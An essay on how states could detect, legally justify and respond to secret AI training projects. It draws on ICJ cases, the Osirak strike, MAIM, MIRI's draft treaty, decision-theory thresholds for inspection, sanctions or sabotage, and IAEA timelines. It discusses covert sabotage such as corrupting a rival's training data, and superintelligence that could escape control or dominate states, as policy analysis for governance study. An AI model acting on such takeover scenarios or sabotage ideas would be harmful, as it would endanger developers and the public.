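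Chips can be counted, as fissile material can be weighed, but companies of all kinds use AI computing, while few have any reason to own enriched uranium. In that respect, AI computing is more like chemical and biological weapons, whose production technology rarely differs from that of ordinary industry. The Committee of Privy Counsellors was impressed by the JIC's work on Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1990s, but found its assessments of chemical and biological weapons less assured, less complete and inclined towards the worst case. The Committee accepted that these weapons were harder to assess, partly because so much of the equipment had civilian uses.

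Photographs from inside a data centre would also reveal less than those from inside a reactor, because racks of chips look the same whatever they are computing. The photographs from Al Kibar were so valuable because the reactor's design was evidence of its purpose, which was to make plutonium and not to generate electricity.

Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic about verifying an AI agreement. His argument covers only the training of models on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers would first have to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and governments would have to set up a limited inspection system that they could quickly extend. If both were done, he argues, the main foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states overcame in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their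 nuclear weapons were based, so governments might agree to disclose where their data centres are.

Baker also reports that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, and that each developed from a weaker system. This is good evidence that inspections can improve, although the record leaves out any violations that went undetected. He concedes that states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks on AI than on nuclear weapons, at least while AI security is a fairly low priority for them.

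Governments strengthened nuclear inspections largely because they had missed so much in Iraq. Allison and Herzog argue that detection generally improves in bursts after crises, while commercial demand keeps improving the tools that can help a state conceal a weapons programme. They express the balance as a simple difference:

relative advantage = ability to conceal − ability to detect

One model of nuclear weapons programmes starts with concealment at 20 points and detection at 50, then has concealment grow along an S-shaped curve while detection rises in steps. The numbers are illustrative, but the same commercial pressure applies to AI itself. Better chips and algorithms make legitimate products cheaper and also let a secret project manage with less equipment.

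When the 1991 war stopped Iraq's nuclear weapons work and inspectors gained access, Iraq was still about two years from its first weapon, according to a revised estimate by Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. Governments therefore had time to learn from what they had missed, which they might not have if they discovered a secret AI project only after it had succeeded.

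## What the law requires as proof before and after harm

Iraq's hidden nuclear work before 1991 was illegal because Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which banned it from building nuclear weapons and required it to let inspectors check its nuclear material. No treaty forbids a state to train a powerful AI model in secret. A government that discovered such a project would have to ask whether it broke any law, which is usually not in doubt after a cyberattack has wrecked a government's computers.

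### Responding to an attack that has happened

Lawyers usually start with the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by a UN body of legal experts. Courts and governments treat most of the articles as existing law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. An accuser therefore has to prove both the link to the state and the breach.

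Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is an act of the state, so if officers of a military intelligence agency wipe a foreign company's computers, their government is responsible. Under Article 8, the conduct of private people, such as hired hackers, counts as the state's only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, has made it hard to prove that a state is responsible for the acts of a group it supports. In 1986, it ruled in Nicaragua's case against the United States that paying, training and equipping the Contra rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the rebels committed those abuses.

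A state that has suffered a wrongful act may take countermeasures to make the wrongdoer comply with its obligations. These are steps that would otherwise break the injured state's own obligations, such as suspending its duties under a trade agreement. They may not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. The injured state must first call on the wrongdoer to comply and, except in urgent cases, offer to negotiate.

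A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong. If there was none, or if the target did not commit it, the supposed countermeasure is itself a wrongful act. According to the Commission's commentary on the articles, a state that relies on its own assessment does so at its own risk.

What a state has to show therefore depends on how it wants to respond:

| Response | What the state must be able to show |
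|---|---|
| Unfriendly but lawful steps, such as refusing visas or ending voluntary aid | Nothing |
| Countermeasures | That the state it is acting against breached an obligation owed to it |
| Force in self-defence | That an armed attack has occurred or, as many states accept, is imminent, and that force is necessary and proportionate |

### How certain judges have wanted to be

The ICJ has no fixed standard of proof. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) argues that the court's many formulas are variants of three familiar standards, the highest of which is proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judge Rosalyn Higgins saw general agreement that "the graver the charge the more confidence must there be" in the evidence. *Annexe 4* (2015), a legal opinion that quotes her, adds that it is far from clear when a charge is grave enough to raise the standard.

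In the Corfu Channel case, the judges applied different tests to two charges about the same event. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and three weeks later British minesweepers found 22 more mines there. Britain accused Albania of colluding with Yugoslavia, alleging that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines. A naval officer named Kovacic testified for Britain that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships at the port of Sibenik. The International Court of Justice (1949) sent two experts to Sibenik and decided that Britain had not proved its case. The judges required more certainty than Britain's evidence provided for a charge of "such exceptional gravity", and concluded that nobody knew who had laid the mines.

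Albania still lost, because Britain also made the narrower charge that Albania must have known about the minefield. Albanian forces were watching the channel closely, and lookouts had orders to report every movement. The nearest mine was only 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken at least two hours. Albania also protested against the British minesweeping but did not complain that anyone had mined its waters.

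The judges accepted this indirect evidence because a state controls its own territory, so outsiders can rarely get direct proof of what happens there. The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt". Albania's control of the territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew, or require Albania to prove that it didn't. But when other states ask for an explanation, a state can't simply say that it doesn't know what happened on its territory.

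A government could reason in the same way about a hidden data centre, since the host country's officials would find it hard to overlook a building that draws hundreds of megawatts. But this would show only that the officials knew about the building, not that they knew its purpose, whereas the purpose of the mines in the Corfu Channel was obvious.

The United States failed to meet the standard in the Oil Platforms case. It claimed self-defence for its attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, which followed a missile strike on a tanker and mine damage to an American warship. Other mines from the same area had serial numbers matching those of known Iranian mines. In 2003 the ICJ called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim. The FBI relied on a similar comparison when it blamed North Korea for the Sony attack. *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards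 for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice* finds the beginnings of a standard in the Nicaragua and Oil Platforms judgments, but describes the position as unclear again since a 2005 judgment on Uganda's war in the Congo.

In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the judges required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide and found that Serbia had not itself committed the 1995 genocide at Srebrenica. But they did find that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it, according to the press release *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007). *Revisiting the Standard of Proof for Charges of Exceptional Gravity* (2023) notes that the court allowed little flexibility even on the killers' intent, although evidence of intent is hard to obtain. Proving the purpose of an AI project to the same standard would probably require documents or insiders.

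These rulings came two to sixteen years after the events, which is too slow for a project that might finish within months. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so in practice each would judge its own evidence.

### Accusing without publishing the evidence

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed that when a state is accused of wrongful cyber operations, the accusation "should be substantiated". They added that tracing an operation to a country's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that country's government. Their report is not binding, and it does not specify how much evidence an accuser should produce or who should see it.

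Several governments have rejected any duty to publish their evidence. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that international law does not oblige a state to reveal its evidence before it acts. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, took the same position in 2018.

An essay in Levite, Lu and colleagues' *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (2022) suggests using private channels, modelled on a 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies discussed dangerous encounters at sea. The accused can then correct a mistake without losing face. An accuser could also use such a channel for a suspected AI project, but doing so would warn the developer that it was being watched.

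### When there is no wrongful act to attribute

Under Article 13 of the Commission's text, a state breaches an obligation only if the obligation binds it at the time of the act. The ICJ held in the Nicaragua case that no general rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself, beyond the limits it has accepted. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, complains that international law leaves decisions about new military technology to defence contractors and commanders, and proposes a body of law for the period before a war. Without one, even proof that a rival's president had personally ordered the largest AI training run in history might not establish a wrongful act.

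The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen apply this reasoning to China in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*. They consider China's AI development extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States, which rules out self-defence. They also think that in most cases it isn't unlawful intervention in American affairs, which removes the most likely ground for countermeasures.

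But Corn and Jensen also argue that some sabotage needs no legal excuse. Secretly corrupting a rival's training data would probably not count as force, and a carefully designed operation might not break any rule. Governments disagree about whether international law has a separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. Wright said in his 2018 speech that it does not, while France's defence ministry said in 2019 that a state's cyberattack on French systems does violate French sovereignty.

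If Corn and Jensen are right, a government would need no proof before tampering with a training run in this way. Under MAIM, covert tampering is one of the first responses a rival would try, so the law would protect an innocent developer least where a false alarm is most likely to lead to action.

The rule that Albania broke, quoted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), is every state's duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. A government might also break this rule by ignoring a laboratory about to release a system nobody could control. However, under Article 14 of the Commission's text, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty only once the event occurs. The judges in the Bosnian case said that Serbia's duty to act began when it learned, or should have learned, of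 a serious risk, but that Serbia could be held responsible only because the genocide then took place.

A state can break a procedural duty before any harm occurs. In 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills on their shared river, the ICJ held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that risks significant harm across a border. If governments accepted a similar duty for AI, an accuser would only have to prove that a risky project had gone ahead without an assessment. But the existing duty covers environmental harm, and extending it to AI would take a new agreement or a bold court ruling.

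A state can also plead necessity, even if the other side has done nothing wrong, though not to excuse aggression. Under Article 25, breaking an obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril", and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Hungary tried this defence after it abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube. The ICJ ruled in 1997 that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain to happen, but that the dangers Hungary feared were too uncertain. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, so a government would struggle to pass this test.

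### Imminence and the bombing of Osirak

The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force before an attack occurs.

Those who think a state may defend itself before it is attacked usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels against British rule in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence still use his words as the strict version of the imminence test.

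An unfinished weapon almost never meets the test of an instant, overwhelming need for self-defence. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel argued that Iraq meant to use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, and that bombing it after start-up would have spread radioactive material. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and declared that Iraq was entitled to redress. Britain's delegate said there had been no such need for self-defence. The United States also voted for the resolution, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, faulted Israel for not exhausting peaceful means.

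The resolution also noted that Iraq had accepted international inspections and that the inspectors were satisfied. This counted heavily against Israel, although the inspectors could vouch only for what Iraq had declared. AI developers have no such inspectors, so an innocent developer would find it harder to show that an attack on it was unjustified.

The Council imposed no sanctions on Israel, and governments have reacted less strongly to some later strikes. It did not condemn the bombing of Syria's reactor at Al Kibar in 2007, although Syria denied that the reactor existed, which gave others little to protest about. Senaratne and Mahingoda argue that states have stretched anticipatory self-defence from a narrow exception into a broad doctrine of preventive force, and their main example is Israel's conflict with Iran. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change,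 and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the recent American campaign against Iran is worse still, because the US government no longer pretended to comply with the law. Both works criticise this trend, and they show that governments sometimes get away with preventive strikes even though that doesn't make the strikes lawful.

Some lawyers prefer a looser test. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to Britain's Foreign Office, proposed that governments facing terrorist groups should consider how likely an attack was, how large it would be, and whether they would get another chance to stop it. Wright adopted these factors for Britain in 2017. Bethlehem also required a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an armed attack was imminent. A government might argue that a training run nearing completion was its last chance to act, but it would still need evidence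 that somebody meant to attack.

### When the developer is a private company

Most leading AI developers are private companies, so a government may not be responsible for what they do. Licensing a company or buying its products does not count as directing its work under Article 8. A state can still become responsible under Article 11 by adopting private conduct as its own. In 1980 the ICJ held that the occupation of the US embassy in Tehran became an act of the Iranian state when Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A state might similarly become responsible for a company's training run if its president declared the run a national project.

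A treaty can avoid the problem by obliging each government to stop prohibited work in its territory. The government's failure to stop the company is then the breach, so the accuser doesn't need proof that the government ordered the work, usually the weakest part of an attribution.

Private ownership does not make a data centre easier to attack lawfully, because a state that bombs a foreign company's chips is using force against whichever country they are in. That country may know nothing about the project. When Iran bombed the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, its targets included Amazon data centres. Just Security concludes that the bombardment "undeniably" began an armed conflict between Iran and those two countries.

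### Whether building superintelligence could count as aggression

Defenders of MAIM think the law, or at least opinion about it, should treat a bid for superintelligence as the first hostile act. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". They regard sabotage as proportionate self-defence because a state that alone had superintelligence might be able to neutralise its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and those rivals could not rely on its promises.

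They were answering Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), three researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, who had criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as calling the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Mazarr later restated the objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He thinks MAIM would commit both sides to starting a war over ambiguous conditions, because nobody could tell when a rival's project had become dangerous enough to attack.

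Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also propose a recognisable red line: AI systems designing their successors without human help. The line matters legally because they expect a project that crosses it to pull far ahead of its rivals within months or years. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the rest. If he is right, a state could rarely show that an attack was imminent.

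Existing law supports the RAND side. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires the use of armed force, which training a model does not involve. Under the ICJ's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, a state may not threaten force if using it would be unlawful, so threatening to bomb a rival's data centres is unlawful if bombing them would be.

The same opinion contains the best legal support for Hendrycks and Khoja. The judges could not decide whether using nuclear weapons in self-defence would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. A government might argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival just as seriously. But the judges were discussing how a state may defend itself, not whether it may treat a rival's research as an attack. The government would also still have to prove its forecast that the superintelligence would threaten its survival.

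Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the danger, just as they changed for nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, since states can change the law by agreeing that it has changed, but states have not yet done so.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would make unlawful

The draft agreement in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would create the missing obligations. Its parties would promise not to develop superintelligence or seek to, and to stop anyone in their territory from doing so. They would also ban earlier steps that are easier to define, including capability research, undeclared chip clusters, training runs above 10^24 operations, further training of existing models above 10^23 operations, and deliberate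 concealment from other parties' national technical means, such as satellites. Runs above 10^22 operations would need a report and inspectors' approval. The 10^24 limit is strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

Under the draft, an accuser would not need to prove a motive, because unauthorised development over the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The same assumption would apply to a company that exceeded the limit to build a better translation program, and the definition includes no way to rebut it. Investigators would not have to determine a developer's intent, the question intelligence agencies have been worst at answering, but some harmless projects would be classed with the most dangerous.

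A party with a complaint would first take it to the accused government, which would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If this didn't settle the matter, an Executive Council would decide whether there had been a violation. It could order more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, and its proactive decisions would need consensus. If that requirement covers findings of violation, either country could block a finding against itself.

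Under Article XII, however, a party could take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council if there was "credible evidence" that someone was working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intended to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, but it would not have to publish its evidence. The Council would review the action afterwards.

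The draft does not define "credible evidence", but the phrase suggests a much lower standard than the "fully conclusive" proof the ICJ demanded in the Bosnian case. How much confidence a government should want before it acts is a separate question. The draft also makes it procedurally easier to attack a suspected site than to inspect it, because a short-notice inspection needs the Council's consent in advance and a Protective Action doesn't. Scher and colleagues hope the complaints procedure is quick enough for parties to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

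Parties would agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. Article XII also covers states that have withdrawn or never joined. A treaty doesn't bind states that never joined, so they could not be in breach of its training limits. To justify acting against them, the draft asserts that self-defence under Article 51 may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence. A government acting against a non-member would therefore be relying on much the same argument that the Security Council rejected after Osirak.

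## How much confidence each response requires, and how long to wait

MIRI's draft agreement would let a government attack an AI project on "credible evidence" without saying how probable the violation has to be. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to put a number on it. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its suspicion is true. If it responds and the suspicion is true, it gains B compared with doing nothing, after subtracting the costs of the response. If the suspicion is false, it loses F. Responding is better than doing nothing when

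p × B > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + B)

If a mistaken response does as much harm as a correct one does good, the response requires 50 per cent confidence. A criminal court that convicts only when it is at least 90 per cent sure is in effect treating convicting an innocent person as nine times as bad as convicting a guilty one is good.

### Three responses and their thresholds

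The figures below for the harm done by a mistaken response are invented, and only their order is easy to defend. An unnecessary inspection wastes some time and annoys the host. Mistaken sanctions damage trade and are awkward to withdraw. Sabotaging an innocent developer destroys property, may kill people and invites retaliation.

| Response | Loss if the suspicion is false (F) | Net gain if it is true (B) | Threshold |
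|---|---|---|---|
| Request an inspection | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Impose sanctions | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Sabotage the project | 300 | 100 | 75% |

In the search of 200 candidates, a site that investigators had flagged once had a 15 per cent chance of being guilty, which would justify an inspection but not sanctions. A second, independent flag raised that chance to 77 per cent, enough to pass all three thresholds. But passing a threshold shows only that a response is better than doing nothing, and a government usually has other options. The next table gives the expected gain from each response.

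| Probability that the suspicion is true | Inspection | Sanctions | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7 | −5 | −240 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | −100 |
| 77% | 38 | 57 | 8 |
| 95% | 47 | 75 | 80 |

At 77 per cent confidence, a government that chose sabotage would do slightly better than one that did nothing and much worse than one that imposed sanctions. To compare two responses, it can apply the same formula to the differences between their losses and gains. Moving from sanctions to sabotage adds 280 to the loss if the suspicion is false and 20 to the gain if it is true, so the threshold is 280 ÷ 300, or about 93 per cent. Sanctions become a better choice than an inspection at about 39 per cent. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and the 93 per cent threshold for sabotage makes his doubt more plausible.

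Some measures barely depend on p. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to restrict progress. A country that did this would have some protection against a secret project it had never suspected, and would have wronged nobody if no such project existed.

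Governments can also start with mild responses and escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja favour this, because early steps show a rival what others won't tolerate and give it a chance to back down. They add that if the rival responds by hardening its data centres and refusing to negotiate, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This behaviour is weaker evidence than they suggest, because an innocent developer that had just suffered a cyberattack would also improve its defences and might well refuse to give its attackers access.

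Judging how bad each outcome would be involves values as well as facts. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists three questions on which reasonable people differ greatly: how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely developers are to make superintelligence safe without a long pause, and how good a future shared with China would be. Two governments that agree on the evidence can therefore have different thresholds for acting, much as Israel and the United States did over the Syrian reactor.

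### What intelligence agencies mean by "likely" and "high confidence"

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) sets fixed ranges for the words American intelligence analysts use to express probabilities. The last column shows the best of the three responses at each level, using the invented costs.

| Term | Probability | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Inspection, from 2% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Inspection |
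| Unlikely | 20–45% | Inspection, then sanctions from 39% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Sanctions |
| Likely | 55–80% | Sanctions |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Sanctions, then sabotage from 93% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Sabotage |

A minister who hears that a secret project is "very unlikely" may conclude that there is nothing to do, even though requesting an inspection would be well worthwhile. "Very likely" covers both 82 per cent, at which sabotage would be a mistake, and 94 per cent, at which it would be the best of the three responses. The minister would have to ask for a number, but analysts may not have a meaningful one. A former analyst complains in The Cipher Brief that the official scale makes finer distinctions than anyone can make in forecasting human behaviour, and that very few of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote or edited used it.

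Confidence levels, as in the Syrian case, describe the evidence behind a judgement. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. In a 1976 experiment described in an article on the CIA's website, the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried to keep the two apart by adding percentages to its judgements and using letters to show how much the analyst trusted the sources. It later dropped the scheme.

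Probability and confidence are still connected. A paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence staff, illustrates this with two imaginary countries. Analysts can sensibly report with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but it makes no sense to report with low confidence that an invasion is almost certain, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. The paper found that agencies define confidence levels differently and that "moderate" seems to have become the default. ODNI's guide to cyber attribution adds to the confusion by defining high confidence as belief beyond reasonable doubt, which is largely a statement about probability.

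"High confidence" therefore can't be turned into a percentage. After a thorough search, analysts could have high confidence that the chance of a secret project is only 10 per cent. They could also put the chance at 50 per cent because they know almost nothing. The formula uses only the probability, so a government that had to choose today, with no prospect of learning more, could ignore the confidence level. The confidence level matters when the government can wait. If analysts have low confidence in their 50 per cent, another month of work might move it to 10 or 90, but if they have already examined everything they can reach, another month probably won't change it.

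### Whether catastrophic stakes justify acting on slight suspicion

A gain of 100 from stopping a dangerous project looks far too small if the project could kill everyone or put one state in permanent control of the rest. If the gain is 10,000 and the loss from a mistake is still 300, the confidence required for sabotage falls from 75 per cent to about 3 per cent. If the gain is a million, it falls to 0.03 per cent. By this argument, a government that waits for strong evidence is reckless.

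In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that a threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. They doubt that the United States or China would normally go to war over a rival's seemingly harmless computing. But they think either might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to prevent the other from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself.

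The trouble is that B is not the size of the catastrophe. A real project might never cause one, and the response might not prevent it. A fuller version is

B = L × q × s − C

where L is the loss from a catastrophe, q is the chance that a real project would cause one, s is the share of that risk the response removes, and C is what the response costs even when the suspicion is true. Suppose L is 10,000, q is 10 per cent, and sabotage removes a fifth of the risk. The benefit is 200. If justified sabotage still costs 100 in damage and retaliation, B is 100, the figure in the first table. The catastrophe was already in the calculation.

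Much depends on s, and sabotage may only delay a project. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers can restart a corrupted training run from an earlier saved version, and that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the small number of war games the essay's author had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

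Hendrycks and Khoja are more hopeful. They argue that developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to hide underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A delay can also be useful if governments use it to negotiate or researchers use it to make AI safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that deterrence could create such a delay, but that the restraint would probably be temporary because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

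A mistaken strike can be catastrophic too. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney gives only about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down if China attacked its AI projects. In the example, sabotage lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8. If it also created a 2 per cent risk of an equally bad nuclear war, the two effects would cancel out, and sabotage's other downsides would make B negative. Even certainty that the project existed would not then justify sabotage.

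*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains a similar calculation for a nuclear first strike. The strike breaks even when the prize for success is

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If D is 10,000 and I is 100, the prize has to be worth about 1,200 to justify a strike that is 90 per cent likely to succeed, and 91,000 to justify one that is 10 per cent likely to. The paper argues that nothing comparable restrains a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate so completely that the loser could not retaliate. That may be true once somebody has won, but a saboteur would strike earlier, while a nuclear-armed target could still retaliate.

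The argument has a further problem as a general rule because, as Delaney observes, the logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals. Russia may have more reason than China to attack American projects because it has less hope of competing. A government that strikes when it is 3 per cent confident accepts odds of about 32 to 1 that its target is innocent. In the search of 200 candidates, it would attack all twelve flagged sites, about ten of which would be harmless. Innocent states could do little to protect themselves. Even a search that found nothing, and would have found a real project nine times out of ten, lowered an initial suspicion of 20 per cent only to just under 3 per cent. At a threshold of 0.03 per cent, no realistic inspection could clear anyone. The threat would then stop deterring, because states that expect to be attacked whether or not they hold back have no reason to hold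 back.

Nobody can measure probabilities that small, either. ODNI's scale starts at 1 per cent, and an analyst has no way to tell a 0.03 per cent chance of a secret project from a 0.3 per cent one. With a figure as large as a million in the calculation, the decision would depend on a probability that somebody had more or less made up.

High stakes justify acting on slight evidence when the precaution would do little harm if mistaken. If every gain in the first table were 100 times larger and the losses stayed the same, an inspection would be worth requesting at 0.02 per cent confidence. Sabotage would be better than doing nothing at 3 per cent, but not better than sanctions until about 12 per cent. A site flagged once is already at 15 per cent, so comparing responses is not enough to protect the innocent. A government also has to estimate honestly how much harm its own mistake could do.

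### What waiting costs

The Justice Department could take almost four years to name North Korean hackers in the Sony intrusion, but a government investigating an unfinished AI project has less time to prevent harm the longer it waits for better evidence.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the project is real, and another month of investigation would settle the question completely. The government can expect to gain 30 by imposing sanctions now. If a month's delay reduces the gain from stopping a real project from 100 to 80, waiting is worth half of 80, or 40, so the government should wait. If the delay reduces the gain to 50, waiting is worth only 25, so the government should impose sanctions now. Investigations rarely settle a question completely, so waiting is usually worth less than in this example.

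A deadline removes the option of waiting, so a response that was worse than another month's investigation may become the best one left. Officials are likely to feel that the deadline also lowers the standard of proof, but the confidence needed to choose a response over doing nothing rises, because a late response is less likely to work. If the gain from sabotage has shrunk from 100 to 50, the threshold rises from 75 per cent to 86. Once sabotage can no longer make any difference, no evidence would justify it.

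A response is in time only if all its stages fit into the life of the project:

time to detection + confirmation + decision + action < time to completion

Suppose a government needs two months to confirm a warning, one to decide, and two for its response to take effect. It needs the warning at least five months before the project is completed. That leaves seven months to notice a 12-month project but only the first month to notice a six-month project, when there may be hardly anything to see. If the government notices each project a third of the way through, it can stop the longer one after nine months, three months before completion, but its response to the shorter one would take effect a month after that project was completed.

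Halving the length of the project cut the time for noticing it by six-sevenths, because the response still took five months. Governments can shorten the response by preparing sanctions while investigators are still working, by agreeing in advance what a given finding will trigger, or by setting time limits like the five days for explanations in MIRI's draft. Skipping confirmation would save the most time for a government that already had its saboteurs in place, but it would then be acting on the 15 per cent rather than the 77.

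### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

Nuclear inspectors have worked to deadlines of this kind for decades. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the agency's goals at the time for detecting a diversion.

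| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same in pure compounds or unused mixed fuel | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

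The conversion times assume that the state has already built the secret workshops it needs and has made and tested the rest of the bomb. The inspectors make this assumption without accusing anyone. When the IAEA maps the routes a state could take to acquire weapons material, it expressly leaves out whether the state intends to take any of them. An AI agreement could set its inspection schedule the same way, so nobody would have to prove a motive before inspectors arrived.

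The numbers date from 1977, when an advisory group proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The agency adopted them as guidelines, not requirements. The false-alarm figure is worth copying, because an AI inspectorate's accusations would be much easier to interpret if it published the rate of false alarms it was prepared to accept.

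Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues that the one-month goal is too long because a state could finish the metal parts in 7 to 10 days. He thinks that estimate is realistic, since Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He also argues that a month is too short for diplomacy, because there would barely be time for the agency's staff to report to its Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council, let alone for the Council to apply pressure. He adds that resistance from member states and a lack of money kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

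For AI, the closest equivalent to a conversion time is how long a hidden stock of chips would need to train a dangerous model. Parshall's 130 or so hidden clusters of 16 chips would need two years for a run of 10^26 operations. At the same speed, 10,000 chips would take about five months and 100,000 about two weeks, so an inspectorate worried about 100,000 missing chips would have to find them within days. If better algorithms cut the necessary operations by two-thirds, even 10,000 chips would need only about seven weeks. Nobody knows whether 10^26 is the right figure. Even the nuclear inspectors' threshold of eight kilograms of plutonium is disputed, and Cochran's organisation wanted to lower it to about one kilogram.

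### How early to draw the red line

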